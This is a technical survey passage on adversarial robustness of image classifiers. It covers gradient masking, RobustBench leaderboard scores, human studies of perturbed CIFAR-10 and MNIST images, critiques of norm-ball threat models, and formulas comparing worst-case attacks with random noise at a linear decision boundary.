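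For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 evenly spaced levels, 17 steps apart, before passing the image to the network. A very small change usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The sign step then adds nothing, and projected gradient descent stays at its random starting point. The attack therefore tests only one random perturbation per image, and its result is almost no evidence of whether the images can be attacked. Attacks can still cause errors, because a shift of 8 steps can push nearly half of the pixels to the next level.

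Athalye and colleagues bypassed such defences by keeping the rounding when computing the network's output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. For defences that randomise the input or the network, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends a brute-force random search of the allowed perturbations as a sanity check on gradient attacks. If the search finds an error on an image that the gradient attack failed to break, something is wrong with the gradient attack. Finding no such error doesn't show that the attack works, because random draws can easily miss errors that fill a tiny part of the ball.

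In a related check on RobustBench, AutoAttack prints a warning whenever Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a model by Xiao and colleagues with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it further, to 7.40%.

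The leaderboard also excludes three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust: those whose gradients are generally zero, those whose output for the same input varies randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. This makes the scores more trustworthy but leaves some defences unranked. Testing these defences requires adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence.

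The problem persisted after the 2018 paper. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined SABRE, a defence that a leading security conference had accepted that year. The original evaluation code contained a bug that masked the gradients, and correcting one line reduced the robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's developers responded with a modified defence that contained a second bug. After Carlini changed one more line, its robust accuracy fell below that of the baseline.

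### Where the scores stand

The highest robust accuracy in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table is 73.71%, up from 66.56% in 2021. It belongs to a model by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), whose accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy) is 93.68%. Of the 10,000 test images, the model gets 632 wrong with no perturbation, another 1,997 are known to be attackable, and no attack so far has succeeded on the remaining 7,371.

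An ordinarily trained network in the same table has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%, so all 9,478 images it labels correctly are attackable. It still averages 73.46% accuracy on images with common corruptions such as fog. These corruptions are not designed to fool the network, though they are often plainly visible and go well beyond the 8/255 ball.

The model MIMIR ranks first in the ImageNet table, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. The last recorded change to these tables was in March 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

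*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a more recent survey, gives higher figures. Its best CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, and its best ImageNet model has 78.80% and 62.12%. Both use MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. mrteymoorian's 2024 submission to RobustBench reports the same robust accuracies and gives AutoAttack as the evaluation method. RobustBench's own tables have lower figures for the same models.

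| Benchmark | Same architecture without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack only (Bunzel) | With MeanSparse, RobustBench table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The likely explanation is a stronger attack. RobustBench aims to show each model's best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure that any valid attack has produced, and AutoAttack is only one such attack. Every such figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lower one is the better estimate. With the lower figures, the MeanSparse models lose their advantage in all four rows and score slightly below the plain models. This doesn't show that MeanSparse does harm, since the plain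 models may not have faced an equally strong attack.

Another reason for care with Bunzel's paper is that one figure caption gives the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model as 64%, while the text and tables give values above 93%. The clean accuracies in the text agree with RobustBench.

Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024, but papers have since reported higher scores. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces the last stage of Bartoldson's network with one that compares distances to typical examples of each class. Robust accuracy rises from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy falls from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the new stage hides gradients, so he attacks two smoother stand-ins for the model, and also runs Square Attack on the model itself. This is a serious attempt at a fair test, but Wang is testing his own defence, and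 his figure of 74.1% for the unmodified network is higher than the leaderboard's 73.71%. Until someone else attacks the modified network, 76.4% is only a weak upper bound on its robust accuracy.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models usually get more unperturbed images wrong than ordinary models, but the size of the gap depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. On unperturbed images, Bartoldson's model is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network in RobustBench's table and 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which scores 99.50%. The first comparison understates the gap because the ordinary network in the table is much smaller than Bartoldson's model.

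Bunzel compared 186 robust models with several baselines. The table gives the average number of percentage points by which the robust models fall short.

| Benchmark | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
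| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Someone choosing a classifier to deploy will care about the first column, since they would be giving up the best ordinary model. The last column is the fairest measure of the effect of adversarial training, because it excludes the difference between older and newer designs. However, it rests on only ten models for CIFAR-100 and nine for the Euclidean budget. The clean accuracies also come from published sources, so differences in training recipes remain.

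Comparing each robust model with the best ordinary one of its own year hardly changes the first column. In Bunzel's data, ordinary classifiers reached 99.50% on CIFAR-10 in 2020 and 91.00% on ImageNet in 2022, and neither score has improved since.

These averages include old and weak models. On average, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 trail the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model by 5.9 points, and the ten most robust ImageNet models trail the best ordinary ImageNet model by 13.1 points.

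### Which images are attackable

Robust accuracy doesn't show which images an attacker can exploit. Croce and colleagues found that robustness differed widely between classes in models trained for the maximum norm, and was especially low for pictures of deer.

Raina and Gales studied individual images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their thresholds of 0.05 for attackable and 0.39 for robust apply to the one-step sign attack. For projected gradient descent with eight steps, they lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. A better attack finds smaller perturbations, so an image classed as robust under the one-step attack may not be robust under a better one. Their paper doesn't give the scale of the pixel values, so the thresholds can't be compared directly with 8/255.

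The order of the images changed much less between the two attacks than the estimated sizes did. For each of three networks, the rank correlation between the two attacks' estimates was at least 0.84 (1 would mean an identical order). Estimates from four other attacks, including the 2013 L-BFGS search, had correlations of at least 0.82 with those from the one-step attack. Some images therefore seem easier to attack than others, whatever the method.

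Raina and Gales call an image universally attackable if it is attackable on every model in a set, and universally robust if it is robust on every one. Adding a model to the set can only shrink either group. To predict which images belong to each group, they trained small detectors on the internal features of three networks and tested them on a fourth, a Wide ResNet. For comparison, they also made predictions from a network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class.

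They scored both predictors with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a predictor flags most of the images in question and few others. For universally robust images on CIFAR-100 under the one-step attack, the detector scored 0.565, the average confidence of the three known networks scored 0.074, and the Wide ResNet's own confidence scored 0.026. With projected gradient descent, the detector's score fell to 0.233 and both confidence measures fell to about 0.006.

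Confidence did almost as well as the detector at identifying universally attackable images, scoring 0.827 against 0.831 on CIFAR-100. Neither score is necessarily impressive, because calling every image attackable would score 0.82 if 70% of them were. Confidence beat the detector, 0.50 to 0.435, at finding the CIFAR-10 images that were robust on the Wide ResNet, including those that were not robust on the other networks. The case against confidence is strongest for images that are robust on every model.

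The linear classifier of the previous section suggests why high confidence doesn't guarantee robustness. Its smallest adversarial perturbation has maximum norm s/‖w‖₁, the score divided by the fastest rate at which an attacker can lower it. Confidence reflects the score but not the rate. A network can assign high confidence to an image that lies close to a decision boundary if its scores change steeply in the attacker's direction.

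## Handwritten digits and the limits of the norm ball

Robust accuracy relies on the assumption that every image in the ball has the same true label as the original image. This assumption is false at large budgets, and it may be false for some CIFAR-10 images even at a budget of 8/255.

### One grey image in every ball

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, every value is within 0.5 of 0.5. With a budget of 0.5 in the maximum norm, the ball around every image therefore contains the same uniform grey image. A classifier can give that grey image only one label. If the label is "3", an attacker can cause an error on any image of another digit by changing it to the grey image. With ten equally common classes, no classifier's ideal robust accuracy can exceed 10%.

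A similar limit applies to any two images of different classes. If the maximum-norm distance between them is D, the image halfway between them is D/2 from each, so no classifier can be robust on both once the budget reaches D/2. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured a smallest distance of 0.737 between MNIST training images of different digits. No classifier can be robust on both images in that pair once the budget reaches about 0.37, and researchers have tested MNIST models at 0.4.

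At smaller budgets the arithmetic rules nothing out, and whether a label survives depends on what people see.

### Digits that changed for people but not for models

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual attack. They looked for small perturbations that change which digit people see but not the model's answer.

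They started from 100 random MNIST test digits. For each one, they took training images of another digit, allowed small rotations, shifts, shears and resizing, and picked the version closest to the original. Then they moved each pixel of the original towards the matching pixel in that version by at most ε. With ε = 0.3, a pixel with value 0.9 and a target of 0.1 moves to 0.6. The procedure doesn't use a model. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

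Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. All forty agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new digit.

| Budget | Labels changed, automated | Labels changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

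The hand-made digits show that the automated method missed many possible changes at 0.4. The figures for 0.3 are likewise only lower bounds on the share of digits whose ball contains a different digit. A third method instead capped the number of changed pixels. It changed 55% of labels by altering an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

They then ran several models on the automated images whose labels had changed. At 0.3, an undefended network gave the new, correct label for 33% of them, and a network adversarially trained at that budget got none right. These percentages rest on only about twenty images. At 0.4, the undefended network was right on 51% and a defence called Binary-ABS on 8%, although Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at that budget. Ordinary attacks at either budget still cut the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, so these results don't make it a better classifier.

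A formal proof of robustness did not protect against these images. Another group had trained a network and proved that its robust accuracy at 0.4 was at least 87%. On all 100 automated images for that budget, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball, and that answer becomes wrong when the human label changes.

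Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network detected that a digit had changed, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced detection somewhat. Training at 0.2 gave little protection at 0.3, where robust accuracy was only 6%, yet the network already did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

Their explanation of how a network with this fault can score well on the test set uses an artificial task. One feature is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. A second feature is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in a tidied dataset the two agree, say, 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature gives the same answer under any change smaller than 1, so its robust accuracy on the dataset is 95% at a budget of 0.99. But a change just above ½ to the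 first feature can flip the true label without affecting the classifier's answer. MNIST has features like the second one because its digits are centred and straightened. For instance, the number of pixels above 0.5 is a fair guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and it remains so under changes of 0.4. Rotating and shifting the digits during training reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

### Class distances and human labels on CIFAR-10

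The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of 0.3 and seems much safer. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, and that every test image is at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. Balls of radius 8/255 overlap only if their centres are within 0.063 of each other.

Yang and colleagues proved that if all the images of different classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. After a perturbation smaller than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class, so the predicted class doesn't change. If the classes are at least 0.212 apart, r is 0.106, more than three times the budget. They concluded that the trade-off between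 clean and robust accuracy is not inherent in these datasets.

This is good evidence that classifiers don't have to fail on the photographs in CIFAR-10, but it has two gaps. First, the theorem depends on the distance between all images that the classes could contain, and the measurements cover only those in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that closer pairs must at least be too rare to show up in the test set. Second, the proof assumes a classifier built with complete knowledge of each class. A nearest-neighbour rule based only on the training images can mislabel a new cat because the most similar training image is a dog, however far apart the training cats and dogs are.

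In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how people classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three team members classified the attacked versions, then the clean ones, and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, served as a fourth rater.

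The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, which implies about 64% on the 2,629 images they saw. Part of the shortfall arises because these images are hard to label even without the attack. The same figures put the people's accuracy on the clean versions below 90%.

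Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the model, often because the attack had made the image look like the wrong animal. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding all 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

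There were only three raters, and they weren't very independent because they came from the team that built the model. The count of 727 could also be too low. AutoAttack stops once the model is wrong and doesn't look for images that would confuse a person, so nobody knows how many of the other balls contain one. Still, the estimate for people is close to a separate prediction by Bartoldson and colleagues, who fitted curves to the results of many training runs. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy however much data and computing power the training uses.

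The two studies are compatible, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between photographs, and an attacked image is not a photograph. A picture of a horse can be far from every picture of a deer in CIFAR-10 and still be 8/255 away from an image that people would call a deer. The ideal classifier in the theorem would label that image a horse, just as the certified MNIST network kept its original predictions. A classifier may therefore be able to reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only by labeling some images differently than people would.

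Later work has added a little to both sides. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes two CIFAR-100 images, a house and a sea, that Stanislav Fort attacked within 8/255 and showed to a lecture audience in November 2024. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. Two images and a restricted choice are weak evidence of how common such cases are. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images, and stresses the amount of training data. This fits the experiments of Yang and colleagues, whose robust networks did much better on training images than on test images.

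At present, poor generalisation causes more of the model's failures than invalid images do. The 727 invalid images account for 28% of the failures, and the other 72% are pictures that the raters could still recognise. Closing the gap with people by scaling up current methods looks hopeless, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

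An image is much less certain to keep its original label when the budget rises above 8/255. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested 99 people on three versions of 100 CIFAR-10 images. People labelled the unaltered images correctly 91% of the time. The other two versions had perturbations of maximum norm 0.1, or about 25/255, which fooled a robust network. Although the maximum norm was the same, people's accuracy was 79% when the attack also tried to preserve structural similarity, a standard score of how alike two images look, and only 36% when the attack tried to reduce that score.

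Their test on MNIST digits, which limited the number of changed pixels, showed a starker contrast. People read 97% of digits correctly after an automated attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average, but only 3% after a member of the team changed 4.5% by hand.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

The ball also leaves out many changes that people would ignore. Sharif and colleagues took two examples from work by Logan Engstrom and others, in which a slight shift and rotation made a network misclassify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. Each altered picture differs from its original by at least 0.87 in the maximum norm and in at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values. A slight shift can change values this much because, if a black area borders a white one, moving the picture by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white, which is the largest change possible.

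Enlarging the ball can't fix this. A ball of radius 0.87 around any image would include these shifts, but also the uniform grey image and many pictures of other things. Training inside a small ball also doesn't help much outside it. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that networks trained to resist maximum-norm perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

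Other norms have the same problem. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) concludes that no single norm can explain all human judgements of similarity. In a behavioural experiment on barely noticeable changes, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that the norm with exponent 3 came closest to matching people's judgements, but with considerable variability. Structural similarity did not match them either.

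Some researchers have replaced the norm with a distance learned from human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses one called LPIPS, which feeds the original and altered images through a neural network and compares the network's internal activations. The attacker may make any change that keeps this distance small. But because LPIPS relies on a neural network, it is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often change which of two images is closer to a third under such a metric.

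Tramèr and colleagues give a reason to expect no perfect replacement for the norm. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image by comparing it with one example of each class and choosing the nearest. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task itself.

Without a distance limit, people have to judge whether an attack's changes are noticeable. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, collected human ratings for attacks that had no norm limit and that their inventors had described as imperceptible. Even the most promising attack left a clear gap between the ratings of real and modified images, and another produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals.

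### Do real attackers stay inside the ball?

So far the ball has served as a rough model of human vision. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that even a perfect model would be irrelevant, because few attackers need their changes to be invisible. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an indistinguishable change to a given input, and found no compelling case.

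People who illegally stream a boxing match can get past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, since their viewers will put up with it. Malware writers can change their code in any way that keeps it working. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

An attacker who can choose the input may not need to perturb it. The attacker can submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training can make this attack easier because it usually lowers clean accuracy. Based on recorded CIFAR-10 scores, an attacker would need an average of about 16 random test images to find an error in Bartoldson's model (93.68% clean accuracy) and about 200 for the best ordinary classifier (99.50%).

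They also tried attacks beyond the 0.3 limit on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, which had withstood every known attack within it. Changing only background pixels at least three steps from any strong ink reduced accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across the digit also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of it. A person can still read the digit in both cases.

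Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the per-pixel limit in 2014, was a co-author and partly disagreed. In a separate passage, he argues that the ordinary test set doesn't represent deployment either, and that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, which depends on whether an attacker can easily find an error and use it again. For each image, the fast gradient sign method picks a single point, which has no volume, yet an undefended network nearly always misclassifies it.

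He suggests choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If a fraction q of inputs come from an attacker who stays within the budget, a model's expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

If the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has no robust accuracy, Bartoldson's model overtakes it when q exceeds about 7.3%. The formula quantifies the objection, but q is hard to estimate, and the result applies only to attackers who stay within the norm ball.

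### The ball as a minimum test

Defenders of the norm ball can grant most of this, because in their view the ball was never meant to describe real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues themselves say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. A tester cannot ask people to label billions of perturbed images, but can assume that images very close to a labelled one share its label.

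For that purpose, the maximum norm has an advantage on MNIST, which *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates with pairs of similar digits. One 7 and one 9 are only 3.21 apart in the Euclidean norm, less than half the size of a 0.25 change to every pixel. In the maximum norm they are 0.996 apart, about four times the size of that change.

Failure inside a small ball is informative even if no attacker would ever use such a perturbation. People recognise most of the pictures on which Bartoldson's model fails, so a classifier that fails on them lacks something that people have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives this as one reason for testing and calls robustness a measure of progress separate from accuracy. Success is less informative, since a single drawn line fooled the MNIST network that withstood attacks within 0.3. The soundness of the test also depends on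 the perturbation budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it is unreasonable to expect a correct answer on a small share of the images, while at 0.4 on MNIST, networks can score better by getting digits wrong.

Researchers originally hoped that a solution to the toy problem would carry over to realistic ones. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues judged that it had not, because the best defences trained on the same metric used to test them. Javier Rando and colleagues were more pessimistic in a position paper first posted in 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* and later renamed *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, and that poor evaluations have often held it back. Research has since moved to large language models, which have no single well-defined task to secure, so it is harder to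 say what counts as a successful attack. This strengthens the case for keeping the norm ball as a benchmark, since researchers can at least agree on when a model has failed it. But more than a decade of work has not solved even this easier problem, which is a reason to doubt that the benchmark will lead to solutions for realistic ones.

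## Attack and noise at a flat decision boundary

A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so short formulas give both the size of the smallest successful attack and the probability of an error under random noise. These formulas show how an attacker can succeed by changing each pixel by less than one grey level, while random noise nearly ten times as strong almost never causes an error. Neural networks have curved boundaries, but near many photographs the curves are gentle enough for the formulas to work well.

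### How far noise moves a linear score

Suppose the classifier computes s = w·x + b and answers correctly while s is positive. The sign step lowers s by ε‖w‖₁. Uniform noise in the same maximum-norm ball instead draws each δᵢ independently between −ε and ε. Each δᵢ has mean zero and variance ε²/3, so each term wᵢδᵢ has variance wᵢ²ε²/3. The variances of independent terms add, so the total change in the score has mean zero and standard deviation

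ε‖w‖₂/√3.

The attack's shift is therefore √3‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the standard deviation of the noise's shift. This ratio is largest, at √(3d), when all the weights have the same magnitude. In that case the attack's shift grows in proportion to d, while the typical noise shift grows only in proportion to √d.

If only one weight is non-zero, the ratio is √3 regardless of image size. Attack and noise then both act through a single pixel value, and noise is a real threat. For example, if an attack needs half the budget, uniform noise causes an error a quarter of the time.

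When many weights contribute, the sum of the noise terms is close to a normal (bell-curve) distribution, and the failure probability is about

p = Φ(−√3 s/(ε‖w‖₂)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, show that the normal formula holds in the limit of large d for noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, provided that no few terms dominate the sum.

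Han and colleagues also analyze classifiers with more than two classes. A ten-class linear classifier has nine flat boundaries around each image, one for each wrong class. A perturbation can cross several boundaries at once, so adding the nine failure probabilities would count some perturbations more than once. They instead compute the exact probability of failure from a nine-dimensional normal distribution. This probability lies between the largest of the nine probabilities and nine times that value.

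### An example with 3,072 pixel values

Suppose an image has d = 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, every weight is +1 or −1, and the score is s = 10. Then ‖w‖₁ = 3,072 and ‖w‖₂ = √3,072 ≈ 55.4.

The smallest adversarial perturbation in the maximum norm is 10/3,072 ≈ 0.00326, or 0.83/255. With the full budget of 8/255, the attack lowers the score by 96.4, from 10 to about −86.

At the same budget, uniform noise changes the score with a standard deviation of 0.0314 × 55.4/√3 ≈ 1.004. An error requires a change of about 9.96 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. At a billion random perturbations per second, the first error would take about three million years on average.

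Normal approximations can be poor this far from the mean, so the figure needs a check. For sums of independent uniform variables, a standard inequality bounds the probability of moving at least z standard deviations in one direction by exp(−z²/2). Here the bound is 3 × 10⁻²², and it does not rely on a normal approximation.

Part of the attack's advantage comes from its greater length. Making the noise equally long, by shifting every value by exactly +ε or −ε at random, multiplies its standard deviation by √3 and raises the failure probability to about 4 × 10⁻⁹. That is a huge increase, but the noise is still harmless in practice, so most of the attack's advantage comes from its direction.

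The failure probability also depends very steeply on the budget. The table shows this probability for uniform noise in the same example, without limiting pixel values to the range from black to white.

| Noise budget | Standard deviations to the boundary | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 9.96 | 10⁻²³ |
| 16/255 | 4.98 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32/255 | 2.49 | 0.6% |
| 64/255 | 1.24 | 11% |

A 1% failure rate under random noise requires a budget of about 34/255, 41 times the smallest attack. A noise test at 8/255 would find no errors in this classifier, while one at 64/255 would find some within a few dozen draws, although the boundary is in the same place.

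### Larger images at the same distance from the boundary

The Euclidean distance from x to a flat boundary is r = s/‖w‖₂, or 0.18 in the example. Substituting r into the noise formula gives

p = Φ(−√3 r/ε).

If r stays fixed as the number of pixels grows, uniform noise with the same budget fails at the same rate. The smallest maximum-norm attack has size s/‖w‖₁. When the weights have equal magnitudes, this equals r/√d, so the attack shrinks as the image grows.

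| Image | d | Smallest attack per pixel value | Failure probability at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 1.64/255 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.83/255 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.12/255 | about 10⁻²³ |

A noise test therefore can't reveal that the larger image is fourteen times easier to attack than the smallest one. (The formula needs a fairly large d. Below 34 values, no perturbation in this ball reaches the boundary, and the failure probability is exactly zero.)

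If the maximum-norm distance instead stays fixed at 0.83/255 as d increases, the Euclidean distance grows as √d, and the failure probability for the 224 × 224 image falls below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a related result for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. As d increases, the gap between ordinary performance and performance under all but a fixed small share of perturbations vanishes, but the gap for worst-case perturbations does not.

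### The square-root-of-d gap

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the general result for Euclidean lengths. They draw noise uniformly from a sphere of radius η around x and ask how large η can be before the failure probability exceeds a tolerance τ. For a linear classifier and any τ below 1/12, the average of this radius over the inputs lies between

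√d r/√(2 ln(2/τ)) and √d r/√(1 − 12τ),

where r is now the average distance to the boundary. At a tolerance of 1%, the noise can be between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times as long as the smallest attack.

In the proof, a flat boundary at distance r cuts a cap off the sphere of radius η, and the failure probability is the cap's share of the sphere's surface. In high dimensions almost all of the surface lies near the equator, so a cap that starts even a little above it is tiny. The cap's share is at most 2 exp(−r²d/(2η²)). Setting this bound equal to τ and solving for η gives the lower of the two limits.

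Fawzi and colleagues checked the gap on support vector machines, an older type of classifier that can be linear or have a curved boundary. The classifiers separated 4s from 5s in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with all images rescaled to a Euclidean length of 1. The noise column gives the largest perturbation length at which no more than 1% of 500 random perturbations changed the answer.

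| Task | Boundary | Smallest attack found | Noise length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| MNIST | Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
| MNIST | Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

The normal formula is more precise than the two limits in the theorem. At a 1% tolerance, it predicts a ratio of √d/2.33, or 12.0 for MNIST and 23.8 for CIFAR-10. The linear classifiers match this almost exactly, though the published attack lengths have only one or two significant digits. The curved classifiers also come close.

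Even when the ratio is large, the attack is small in absolute terms only if the boundary is close. Fawzi and colleagues use a toy task to show how this can happen with an accurate classifier. Each picture contains one vertical or one horizontal line. Pictures with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter, by a at every pixel, and those with horizontal lines are darker by the same amount. A linear classifier can add up all the pixels and get every picture right, but every picture is only √d·a from the boundary. With a = 0.1/√d, that distance is 0.1 at any picture size, while the length of noise that the classifier tolerates grows with d. At d = 2,500, the tolerated noise is at least 15 times as long as the distance to the boundary.

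For pictures of 2 × 2 pixels, a quadratic classifier can respond to the direction of the line. The pictures' distance to its boundary is 0.71, whatever the value of a. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to attack comes from classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. The example is good evidence that a classifier can be accurate while relying on something a small change can disrupt, but the CIFAR-10 results don't support the general conclusion well, because the quadratic and cubic classifiers were more accurate than the linear one and just as easy to attack.

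### Partly random noise

A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied perturbations between pure noise and a full attack. An attacker looks for the shortest adversarial perturbation that combines only m randomly chosen directions. With m = d this is an ordinary attack, and with m = 1 the attacker can choose only how far to go along one random line.

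For a flat boundary, the shortest such perturbation has a length of about

r√(d/m).

This follows because the m directions capture about m/d of the squared length of w. The steepest available direction therefore lowers the score about √(m/d) times as fast as the best direction overall, and the attacker has to go about √(d/m) times as far. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times as long as a full attack. In the example with 3,072 values, a full attack has a Euclidean length of 0.18 and an attack within 31 random directions has a length of about 1.8, which is still less than half the length of about 4.3 that random noise needs to cause an error 1% of the time.

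They tested the formula on the small network LeNet and two larger ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 random images, they searched for a full attack and for an attack within a random subspace, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d. They then divided the measured ratio by √(d/m), which should give 1. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10, a good fit for a formula derived from a linear model, although the tests cover only perturbations that the attacker partly controls. Results for individual images also varied more as m fell, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST.

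The directions need not be fully random. In one demonstration, the attacker could only add shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A faint combination of them made a network classify a flowerpot as a pineapple.

### How flat the boundary has to be

The formula holds only if the boundary stays nearly flat over the length of the perturbation. If the boundary curves like a sphere of radius R, then at a sideways distance L from the point nearest to x, it is about L²/(2R) away from the flat approximation. A partly random perturbation has length about r√(d/m), nearly all of it sideways, so this gap is about r²d/(2mR). The gap is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/(2m).

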